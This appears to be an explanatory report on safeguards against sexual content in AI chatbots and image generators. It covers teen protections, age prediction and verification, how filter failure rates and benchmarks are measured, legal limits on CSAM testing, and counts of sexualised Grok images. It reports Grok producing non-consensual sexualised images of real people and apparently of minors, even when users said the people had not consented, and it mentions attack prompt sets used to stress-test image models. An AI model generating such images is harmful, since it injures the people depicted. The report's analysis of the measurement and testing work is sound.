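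These tests measure only the last reply in a fixed conversation. OpenAI also runs tests that simulate a user over many turns and count any bad reply, but these cover only mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. They can reveal problems that the fixed tests miss. On the fixed self-harm test, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor, with 6.6% bad replies compared with 6.3%. In the simulated conversations, its rate was 9.9% compared with 3.3%, although OpenAI saw no such increase in trials with real users. OpenAI reports no equivalent test for long sexual role-play, so a similar weakness there could go unnoticed.

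### Companion chatbots and teenagers

Companion chatbots are mainly for role-play with a lasting character, such as a friend or partner. They can harm a teenager without producing any explicit content, so the rules for them have to cover romance and emotional dependence too.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that let the company's chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The document barred them from describing sexual acts to a child, so a filter for explicit content would not have stopped the conversations the document allowed. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage allowing them. It then said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic talk with teenagers. In January 2026 it announced that it would cut off teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a new version, though they could still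 use its general assistant.

Character.AI, whose users chat with characters that other users have made, went further by ending open-ended chats with characters for under-18s in late November 2025. It offered them more structured activities instead, such as interactive stories. The company already banned pornographic content for everyone and was facing lawsuits from parents, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself. Removing the chats is more reliable than filtering them because the service doesn't have to judge thousands of ambiguous replies. But it also takes away harmless role-play and protects only the teenagers whom the company correctly identifies as minors.

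xAI took nearly the opposite approach. In July 2025 it added animated companions to Grok, including Ani, an anime-style woman who flirted with users and could appear in lingerie. Apple's App Store listed the Grok app as suitable from age 12 at the time. When the Spicy mode for video arrived the next month, The Verge reported that users only had to select a year of birth.

OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but changes how it behaves for them. In December 2025 it published principles for users under 18 that called for extra care with romantic or sexualised role-play. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026), published in August, announced a separate version that should also avoid romantic language and should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), the chatbot should not call itself a friend either. Allison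 Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that her team had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to "develop a relationship to it".

Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT for Teens and judged it an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the group found failures in five areas. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) said that guardrails OpenAI had promised were not working as described. The rating covers the whole product, so it doesn't give a failure rate for sexual content. It is still a reason not to rely on OpenAI's low figures for under-18s, which measure the model's replies to selected cases and not a teenager's whole experience of the app.

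Developers who build on other models can use some of these rules. OpenAI publishes teen-safety policies, which developers can give to a moderation model that follows written instructions.

### Four ways to establish a user's age

All of these rules depend on knowing who is under 18. Services use four main methods, and their mistakes have different consequences:

| Method | Adult taken for a minor | Minor taken for an adult | Privacy cost |
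|---|---|---|---|
| Stated date of birth | Usually a typing mistake, which the user may have to correct with proof | Gets the adult version at once | Low |
| Prediction from behaviour | Gets the teen version until they prove their age | Gets the adult version, and nobody notices | The service analyses everyone's activity |
| Estimate from a face | Has to show a document or stay restricted | Gets the adult version with a "verified" label | A company processes a picture of the user's face |
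| Identity document | Stays restricted if they have no accepted document | Usually needs an older person's document | A company handles the user's name, photograph and date of birth |

**Stated age.** Asking users their age fails whenever a child lies. In 2022 Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reported that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had given an adult age. No comparable figure exists for chatbots, but children have the same reason to lie to them. A stated age under 18 is more reliable, because few adults claim to be minors.

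**Prediction from behaviour.** ChatGPT's system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, even if the user gave an adult date of birth. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may consider the general topics of conversation, the times of day someone uses the service, how they use it and how old the account is. The prediction can change, so the system may move an adult to the teen version after months of ordinary use.

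The operator has to decide how likely it must be that a user is a minor before the restrictions apply. Let *p* be that probability, *C* the harm of treating a child as an adult, and *A* the harm of treating an adult as a child. Restricting the account does less expected harm when:

*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *A*, which means *p* > *A* / (*A* + *C*)

If an operator considers giving a minor the adult version nine times as bad as giving an adult the teen version, it should restrict anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a minor. Adding erotica to the adult version would make the first mistake worse and so lower the threshold. At 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%, and many more adults end up in the teen version. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes the same preference without giving a number. When the company is unsure of someone's age, it applies the safer version.

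Press reports are the main source for error rates. Engadget, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's system had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system was foolproof. The Next Web reported an error rate of about 10% in internal tests, without separate rates for minors and adults. Both figures predate the launch of the teen version, so the current system may do better.

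The reports don't include the rate at which the system mistakes adults for minors, but that rate matters because most users are adults. Suppose a service has 100 minors and 900 adults. If it misses 12% of the minors and wrongly restricts 5% of the adults, 12 minors get the adult version and 45 adults get the teen version. About a third of the people in the teen version would then be adults. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, some adults complained in early 2026 that ChatGPT had given them the teen version, and they worried about the privacy risks of proving their age.

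Adults whom OpenAI has placed in the teen version can prove their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. If it confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting that person's age. This is convenient for adults, but a child who passes the check once loses the protection of later predictions. Not every account can use the check, but adults moved into the teen version by an updated prediction always can.

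Selfie age checks are most likely to wrongly reject young adults. A cut-off of 25, as in the earlier example, would reject most 24-year-olds, who would then need to show a document. Documents state the date of birth, so document checks fail mainly when the document is forged, borrowed or unreadable. A 2025 trial for the Australian government put the overall accuracy of document checks at about 97%.

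OpenAI says its contractor Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. That is better than keeping copies, though the service only needs to know whether the user is an adult. Biometric Update criticised OpenAI for describing the process as fast and simple without using plain terms such as "facial recognition". It also noted that Roblox, Reddit and Substack use Persona, so a leak at Persona could affect users of many services.

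In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform, said that a breach at a customer-service contractor might have exposed identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. For someone who wants to read erotica, a leak could reveal that interest along with their name. ChatGPT users can avoid that risk by letting OpenAI guess their age, but OpenAI then keeps analysing their activity to do so.

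## How is the failure rate measured?

Researchers and companies use four measurements of how often a guardrail fails, and each divides the failures by a different total. Depending on the measurement, the same service could have a failure rate of 5%, 2.5%, 40% or 0.0025%. The lowest figure is the rate in live use. It matters most to the public, but companies rarely publish it and outsiders can only estimate it.

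### Four measurements

| Measurement | Failures counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on labelled examples | Forbidden items that a filter lets through | All forbidden items in the collection |
| Yield on test requests | Requests that end in forbidden output | All requests in the test set |
| Attack success rate | Times that testers deliberately obtain forbidden output | Attempts, or targets attempted |
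| Live rate | Forbidden images that reach users | Millions of images delivered |

Suppose a service's request filter misses 5% of forbidden requests, and its model turns half of the missed ones into harmless pictures. In a test set made up entirely of forbidden requests, 2.5% would then yield a forbidden picture. A tester who makes 20 independent attempts at the same forbidden picture has about a 40% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.975^20). If only one live request in 1,000 is forbidden, users receive about 25 forbidden pictures per million requests, or 0.0025%.

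These numbers also change for different reasons. Adding an equal number of harmless requests to the test set would halve the yield, even if the service stayed the same. *InGuard*'s safety rate of about 98% covers 10,000 requests, of which roughly 3,000 were harmless. An attack success rate depends on the testers' skill, patience and knowledge of the system, so a low rate may mean that the guardrail is strong or that the testers were weak. The live rate doubles if twice as many people ask for forbidden pictures.

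Published failure rates that seem to conflict may both be right, because they can measure different things. OpenAI's free moderation model missed about 70% of sexual images in an independent test, which is the miss rate of one filter at one threshold. OpenAI reported that its Sunburst image model showed a forbidden picture for 0.52% of sexual test requests, but that figure covers the whole product, including the model and several filters. The rate also depends on the requests used. In the tests by Li, Xiong and colleagues, ESD failed on 44% of ordinary requests but 76% of optimised ones.

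Studies can also count failures differently. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generated two images for each request and counted a failure if its judge flagged either one. If each image has an independent 50% chance of being flagged, this rule gives a failure rate of 75%, while generating one image per request would give 50% for the same model.

### From a miss rate to a day's traffic

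A filter that looks accurate in a test can still be wrong most of the times it blocks something, because forbidden requests are rare in live use. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 0.1% are forbidden. Its filter has a 5% miss rate and a 1% wrongful-block rate:

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests (10,000) | 9,500 | 500 |
| Permitted requests (9,990,000) | 99,900 | 9,890,100 |

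The filter makes 109,400 blocks, and only 9,500 of them, about 9%, are correct. With *b* for the share of requests that are forbidden, *m* for the miss rate and *w* for the wrongful-block rate:

share of blocks that are correct = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*w*]

On a test set with 1,000 forbidden and 1,000 permitted requests, the same filter would make 950 correct blocks and 10 wrongful ones, so 99% of its blocks would be correct. This percentage differs only because the proportion of forbidden requests has changed. A company that wants to know how many innocent users it will block has to test on a realistic mix of requests or use the formula to adjust its results.

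Reducing wrongful blocks is the most effective way to raise the share of blocks that are correct, which is now 9%. Cutting the wrongful-block rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to about 49%. Cutting the miss rate from 5% to zero would leave it at about 9%, though it would stop the 500 forbidden requests that now get through.

The 1% figure may also overstate wrongful blocks in live use. Developers often measure them on harmless requests that are hard to classify, such as those for medical drawings or swimwear, and most live requests are much easier. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of the hard requests might block far fewer than 99,900 permitted requests a day.

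Tests that find no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1%. For the service above, a rate of 0.1% on forbidden requests would mean ten failures a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

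Even that limit applies only to requests like those in the test. If the tester wrote 3,000 versions of 30 ideas, the results are not independent and the true rate could be well above 0.1%. Users may also think of requests that the tester never considered.

### Where the test requests come from

Most published yields come from shared sets of requests, called benchmarks. Researchers have built them in quite different ways.

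Schramowski and colleagues built I2P in 2022 from Lexica, a searchable collection of pictures made with Stable Diffusion. They used 26 search terms covering seven kinds of content, including sexual content, violence and self-harm. For each term, they collected the prompts behind the top 250 pictures, which left 4,703 prompts after they removed duplicates. Lexica's search matched pictures by meaning, so many of the prompts contain nothing explicit, and an automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of them toxic. I2P is therefore a good test of whether a model produces disturbing pictures that nobody plainly asked for, but a weaker test of how it responds to direct requests for them.

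For *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) gathered about 70,000 requests from five public collections. Three language models sorted the requests into categories, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed. Human labels on a random sample matched the automatic ones about 94% of the time. The team chose 2,669 requests, 297 of them sexual, to test image generators.

*Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines I2P with three other collections. Ren and colleagues noticed that most I2P requests rarely produce a forbidden picture, which makes testing inefficient. If a request produces one only once in five tries, 80% of its pictures would be harmless even without a safeguard, so those pictures can't show whether the safeguard works. The researchers therefore generated five pictures per request and made smaller sets from the requests that produced a forbidden picture at least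 four times. This reduced the nudity requests from 4,518 to 1,539.

The results of nine concept-removal methods on the full and reduced nudity sets had a correlation of 0.984, so the reduced set is reasonable for comparing methods. It is less reliable for measuring the size of the effect, since the figure for one method, SEGA, changed from 38.8% to 58.4%. Luck also affects which requests pass the selection. A request that succeeds 60% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding in at least four of five tries, and if it does, it will probably do worse when retested.

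To build RevGen, a benchmark published in 2026, the *InGuard* team collected images from the internet and had a model that can interpret images write requests in English and Chinese meant to reproduce them. The team then grouped similar requests and limited how many it took from each group. The resulting 10,000 requests include 2,400 pornographic and 2,104 gory ones. RevGen also includes harmless requests close to the boundary, so testers can measure wrongful blocks.

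### What a low score on an old benchmark means

*InGuard* ran RevGen and the older benchmarks on five recent open-weight models without guardrails, using the same automated judge throughout. The table gives the share of pornographic requests that produced a picture the judge flagged. Ring-A-Bell is a set of attack prompts that its developers optimised against early versions of Stable Diffusion.

| Model | I2P | T2ISafety | Six-CD | Ring-A-Bell | RevGen |
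|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 16.49% | 15.96% | 46.28% | 50.00% | 64.08% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 4.26% | 12.77% | 26.06% | 44.83% | 51.71% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 12.77% | 19.15% | 55.32% | 60.34% | 76.92% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 3.21% | 2.96% | 11.17% | 52.78% | 30.50% |
| InternVL-U | 4.26% | 8.86% | 17.02% | 44.83% | 47.08% |

RevGen's requests produced flagged images in 30.50–76.92% of cases, compared with 3.21–16.49% for I2P. Qwen-Image-2512 produced explicit images for more than half of RevGen's pornographic requests, although its I2P results alone might suggest that it rarely does so. A low I2P score is therefore poor evidence that a recent model is safe when someone asks directly for explicit images.

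The wording of the older requests probably explains part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text. It was 2,587 for I2P and 86 for their own polished requests. They argue that the older requests produce forbidden pictures mainly through ambiguity and chance. If newer generators follow requests more closely, they should produce fewer forbidden pictures by accident but still be able to draw explicit ones on request.

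Low yields also make improvements hard to detect. The percentages for the first three models in the table are consistent with samples of only 188 requests from I2P, T2ISafety and Six-CD. If so, 4.26% is eight pictures. A new safeguard that halved the rate would leave four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the gap between I2P and RevGen is far too large to be due to chance.

RevGen's pornographic category includes requests for lingerie and see-through clothing, but the judge flagged a picture as pornographic only if it showed genitals, nipples or an explicit sexual act. A model that drew ordinary lingerie as requested would therefore lower the yield, so the yield for plainly explicit requests could be higher than the table suggests.

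The way requests are selected can raise a benchmark's failure rate. Zhang and colleagues removed requests that did not produce the intended content on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, then included both models among the eight they tested. The two models' average failure rates, 92% and 89%, are partly a result of that choice.

An average across categories can also hide progress in one of them. In the same study, the average failure rate over 14 categories rose from 79% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 92% for Stable Diffusion 3, while the rate for explicit pornography fell from 98% to 83%.

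Researchers still use I2P. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (June 2026) tests its method on all 4,703 I2P requests. Using I2P makes sense for comparing new methods with old ones and for catching nudity that nobody requested. But a developer who wants to know how a current model responds to people seeking explicit images should add direct requests and test deliberate attacks separately. Old attacks can also become less effective. MMA-Diffusion, another set of attack prompts tuned to earlier models, produced flagged pictures only 1.24–25.53% of the time on the five recent models.

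### Can software judge the pictures?

Few research teams can pay people to examine every picture, so most use an automated judge. The judge's mistakes affect the reported failure rate, so researchers need to compare its judgments with people's.

Human annotators also disagree. For *T2ISafety*, two annotators independently labelled each harmful or private image, and a third labelled those on which they disagreed. The majority label became the reference, and the team used these labels to train and test a judge called ImageGuard.

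Simple agreement is a misleading way to compare a judge with people when most pictures are harmless. Suppose a judge and a person each flag 10% of pictures at random. They will still agree 82% of the time, mostly on harmless pictures. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If an automated judge and people agree on 94% of the pictures, and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.67. ImageGuard scored 0.656 for harmful content on pictures from a generator that had not supplied its training data, while a simpler judge based on CLIP scored 0.169. ImageGuard's agreement with people is useful but leaves many disagreements, especially on vague categories. Its F1 on the team's test set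 was 0.930 for sexual content and 0.469 for humiliation.

Judges usually do best on the dataset their developers built. *T2ISafety* reports that one judge, Multiheaded, had an F1 of 0.94 on its own data and 0.50 on UnsafeBench. Different definitions of harm may explain some of the drop, but a judge chosen for its published accuracy can still be much less accurate on a researcher's own data.

Zhang and colleagues simplified the task by giving the judge the forbidden details each request was likely to produce, so it only had to check for those. With this method, a small model with 3 billion parameters was right 91.8% of the time. The method works well when the forbidden content is what the request describes, but it could miss nudity that the generator adds when asked for a violent scene, because the judge would be checking for details such as blood.

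A judge's errors distort low failure rates the most. If the judge finds a share *s* of forbidden pictures and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, a researcher can estimate the true rate with:

true rate = (flagged rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the classifier flags 95% of explicit images (*s*) and 2% of the rest (*f*). Correcting for these errors raises RevGen's result on Qwen-Image-2512 from a flagged rate of 51.71% to a failure rate of about 53%. It lowers I2P's result on the same model from 4.26% to 2.4%, a drop of nearly half.

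The real judge in that comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus, probably flagged a smaller share of harmless pictures than this. It flagged sexual content in only 0.12–0.53% of pictures from RevGen's non-pornographic requests. The team also checked about 1,000 of its labels by hand and found that more than 98% were correct. But the same model labelled the benchmark data used to train InGuard, so InGuard's results partly measure how well it learned to match the judge's labels.

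The choice of pictures for a manual check matters as much as their number. If 1% of a service's pictures are forbidden, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten. A judge that missed all ten and made no other mistakes would be 99% accurate. A better check samples flagged and unflagged pictures separately, and takes extra unflagged ones from requests likely to produce something forbidden.

### Estimating a live total from outside

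Outsiders can estimate how many forbidden pictures a service has produced in real use when the service publishes its pictures. Researchers have done this for Grok, which posted pictures publicly on X. They take a random sample, find the share that is forbidden, and multiply it by the total number of pictures.

Suppose a generator has posted 2 million pictures, and a researcher's judge flags 150 in a random sample of 10,000. That is 1.5%, or an estimated 30,000 forbidden pictures in total. The usual 95% interval for sampling error runs from about 25,000 to 35,000. But if the judge finds 95% of forbidden pictures and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, the corrected estimate is about 21,000, which is below the whole interval. Because the interval doesn't account for the judge's errors, it can make an estimate look more certain than it is.

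Several other errors can be larger than either of these:

- The sample may not be random. Searching for words such as "bikini" finds more sexualised pictures than a random draw, and a platform's search tool may favour popular posts.
- The total may itself be an estimate. If the true number of pictures is 3 million and not 2 million, every result is too low by a third.
- The platform or its users may delete forbidden pictures before the researcher collects them, which lowers the estimate.
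- A researcher who samples during a wave of abuse and applies the share to a whole year will overestimate the total.
- Private pictures do not appear in the sample at all, and people may behave differently when nobody else can see their requests.

The definition of failure can change the total more than any of these, since there can be many more sexualised pictures than explicit ones. Researchers should publish a separate count for each definition, along with the sampling method and the judge's error rates.

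The company could avoid most of these problems. It knows how many pictures it delivered, including private ones, and could have people review a random sample each month. It would still need to define a failure carefully and check the reviewers' work.

### When the test itself is a crime

The usual ways of measuring a yield don't work for CSAM, because the test itself can be illegal. In the UK it is a crime to create or possess CSAM, including AI-generated images, so a developer who tests a generator's safeguards by requesting such an image could commit an offence if the safeguards fail. OpenAI says US law forbids such tests. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says companies have mostly had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods".

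Testers use several substitutes, but each is incomplete. Thorn's separate checks for adult nudity and realistic children show whether a model can produce each, but not how often it would combine them. The child-in-glasses test by Creţu and colleagues measures how often a model produces a combination, but only a harmless one. A company can also send forbidden requests to its request filter and stop before the generator runs, but this tests only the filter. Organisations that may lawfully hold verified abuse images can test a classifier on them, which gives the classifier's miss rate but not the number of new images a generator would produce.

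The EU addressed this problem when it banned AI systems that generate CSAM. Under recital 13 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming and evaluation to assess whether a system complies with it. This applies where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which covers people who had a lawful reason for an act that would otherwise be an offence. A company in a country without a suitable defence therefore cannot rely on the recital alone. The recital also refers to tests of compliance with the ban, so it may not cover an academic comparing erasure methods.

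In November 2025, UK ministers proposed a power to designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. They proposed it because developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked, according to a UK government policy paper. The proposal also covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, according to Hanson (2025), the Home Office minister responsible for the amendments, in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*.

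Authorised testers could assess models before release, when a developer can still change the training data or delay the launch. AISI expects the government to authorise only a few organisations, under strict conditions that AISI will help the Home Office design. Restricting access makes sense because a successful test creates illegal material that somebody must store securely and destroy, but it also means few outsiders will be able to check a company's results. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners thought the plan did not go far enough.

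The power is now part of an Act of Parliament, but testing may not have begun. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces, reports that the Act received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026 and that only certain provisions came into force on June 29. In late August, the official text of the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked a related offence as not in force. That offence covers making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, and carries a maximum sentence of five years. It has defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for the regulator Ofcom, but none specifically for AI developers or researchers.

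The testing defence would fill that gap, but only after ministers make the regulations and authorise a tester. Until then, a developer who deliberately generates CSAM to test a model cannot use the scheme as a defence. The UK government's May 2026 factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, describes the defence as a power to permit relevant organisations to hold such tools for purposes including testing. It names no organisation that has received permission.

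## What have outside tests found in Grok and rival products?

Grok posted its pictures publicly on X, so outsiders could count the sexualised ones. According to the two largest counts, it posted an estimated 1.8 million in nine days and 3 million in eleven days, around the start of 2026. Later changes sharply reduced such pictures on X but did much less in Grok's own app and website. Testers have also obtained nudity from OpenAI's and Google's image models, but they were trying to defeat the guardrails, so their results are weak evidence of what ordinary users get.

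### How the requests spread

Grok has generated images since August 2024. Reports appeared in May 2025 that X users were replying to women's photographs and asking Grok to remove the women's clothes. Grok replied publicly with an edited picture, usually of the woman in a bikini or lingerie. These requests became much more common that December.

On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from the Grok account in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. The trend had already started, so these numbers can't show how much of the increase Musk caused.

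Several product choices made the abuse easy, including letting anyone on X reply to a stranger's photograph and have Grok edit it. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. Many of the posts only asked Grok a question, but at least a quarter requested an image.

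X also published each result automatically, and until January 9 anyone could use the feature for free. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a follow-up to Bouchaud's report, says that simple requests worked and that users didn't have to get around a safeguard.

Blocking celebrities' names would have prevented few of these pictures. Only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed a public figure whom the software recognised, so most of the others probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers. Bouchaud also found Islamic State propaganda that included images of executions, and other users had Grok add blood and bruises to photographs of women.

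xAI seems to have had very few people working on these problems. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

### Why the totals differ

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, produced the highest total of sexualized Grok images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reprints its results. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives an hourly estimate by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports a much lower figure from Copyleaks, a company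 that detects AI-generated material.

| Count | Period | Pictures examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Random sample of 20,000 | Realistic sexualised pictures of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
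| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53%, with no total |
| Oh | 24 hours on January 5 and 6 | Pictures posted by the Grok account | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" pictures | About 6,700 an hour |
| Copyleaks | December 31 | The stream of pictures it observed | Non-consensual sexualised pictures | About one a minute |

CCDH classed 12,995 of its 20,000 pictures as sexualised and applied that share to the 4.6 million that Grok posted over the 11 days, which gave an estimate of about 3 million. Because the sample was large, the 95% margin of sampling error is only about 30,000 pictures either way. The definition of "sexualised" affects the estimate far more. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it covered realistic pictures of a person in a sexual position, in underwear,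 swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. An ordinary beach picture would count, so the 3 million figure is not an estimate of explicit content.

CCDH's total isn't an estimate of non-consensual pictures either, because CCDH didn't look at the requests. The total includes pictures of invented people and any pictures that users wanted of themselves. Those users were probably a small minority, judging by the study of Grok conversations described earlier.

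Much of the gap between the New York Times's total and CCDH's exists because the Times counted only images of women and covered two fewer days. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that almost 2 million of CCDH's images showed women, close to the Times's 1.8 million. This agreement is useful because CCDH is not a neutral party. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026.

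The newspaper's figure is more likely too low than too high. The newspaper used one AI model to find women and another to identify sexual images, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The article links to OpenAI's moderation model, which missed many sexual images in the independent test described earlier but wrongly flagged almost none.

Oh's hourly figure works out at about 161,000 pictures a day, the lowest of the three large estimates. The New York Times estimate averages 200,000 a day, and CCDH's averages 273,000. Oh's figure covers a single day, so multiplying that daily number by 11 wouldn't give a reliable total for the whole period.

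Copyleaks estimated a rate of one picture a minute, less than 1% of Oh's, and called its estimate conservative. It counted only pictures it judged non-consensual, on the day the surge began, and the stream it observed may have been a small part of Grok's output.

Whatever the exact total, Grok posted these pictures on an unusual scale. The New York Times compared Grok with MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because the MrDeepfakes videos were sexual, while many of Grok's pictures showed people in swimwear.

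### How many pictures showed children?

CCDH found 101 sexualised pictures of likely children in its sample, or 0.5%, which scales up to about 23,000. Because the estimate is based on so few pictures, its 95% interval is proportionally wide, from about 19,000 to 28,000. That range doesn't account for mistakes in judging age.

The 2% in Bouchaud's report is the share of pictures, about 400 of 20,000, that Google's Gemini model classified as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That group includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and children in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud checked these pictures by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the whole sample.

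CCDH's share is more than three times Bouchaud's, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Bouchaud's sample ended on January 1, just as the surge began, and CCDH also counted sexual poses and fluids. Both studies had to judge age from appearance, which is least reliable for older teenagers. However, some children in Bouchaud's sample appeared to be under five, too young to be mistaken for adults.

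Vergnolle describes the 23,000 pictures as CSAM, which goes further than the evidence. CCDH counted sexualised pictures of people who looked like children, and its definition included swimwear. Some of those pictures would be illegal in many countries, but CCDH's count doesn't show how many.

On January 15, 29% of the sexualised pictures of children in CCDH's sample were still available on X, according to Engadget. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the picture's direct web address could open it.

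### Did the fixes work?

On January 9, X limited the Grok account to making pictures for paying subscribers. (The New York Times dates the change to January 8.) AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the pictures before the change and almost all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making pictures at the same rate, the total would have fallen by 78%.

The change limited requests to paying users but didn't restrict what they could ask for. People who didn't pay could easily get around it by using X's "Edit image" feature or Grok's own app and website.

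X made its next change on January 14, when it said the Grok account would no longer produce "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". AI Forensics had found people in minimal clothing in about half of the images from late December, and it found them in fewer than 10% of those from January 13 and 14. This is the largest measured improvement, but the new rule can't explain all of it, because the second sample began before X announced the rule. The limit on free users or an unannounced change may have contributed.

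The new rule was also narrow. About a week later, Conger and colleagues reported that requests for bikinis mostly failed but that Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A woman who never agreed to either kind of picture might see little difference between them.

The January changes mainly protected people on X. Grok's app and website could still produce content depicting full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), a summary of the update, reports that on January 19 researchers were still finding suspected minors in output from Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. Almost 10% of an earlier set of 800 recovered items showed photorealistic, very young-looking people in sexual acts.

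These collections can't show what share of Grok's private output was sexual, because AI Forensics did not randomly sample everything users made. They are still strong evidence that the app lacked effective safeguards against some of the most serious content.

By March 19 xAI had restricted Grok Imagine on the app and website to paying subscribers. Like the January 9 change, this reduced the number of people who could use the tool but did not make it safer for the people in the photographs. The restriction may still have deterred some casual users.

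In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated content was still on the Grok platform. This shows that xAI had not removed the pictures, but their presence alone doesn't prove that the generator was still failing, because users may have made some of them before the fixes.

The most worrying later finding is that Grok produced sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), published in October, attributes this finding to Reuters tests. A filter can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented, but here the safeguards failed even though users had provided that information. The article doesn't date the tests, so they may not describe Grok as it was in October.

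These later reports support the conclusion that Grok's problems lasted beyond January, but none includes a failure rate, so they don't show how common the problems are now.

### What Musk and xAI said

Musk at first treated the trend as a joke, writing on January 2 that he couldn't stop laughing at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. The next day he said anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

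That is a reasonable rule for users, but it doesn't cover the company's part in making the images. A social network usually hosts what other people have made, whereas xAI's own model produced these images. AI Forensics argues that the company could have foreseen the misuse, because the requests were simple and the system worked as intended.

On January 14 Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." The counts from X don't directly contradict his statement, because they covered revealing clothing and sexual poses and did not count nudity separately. The findings from the app are much harder to reconcile with it. Besides the material that AI Forensics found, Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation said people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

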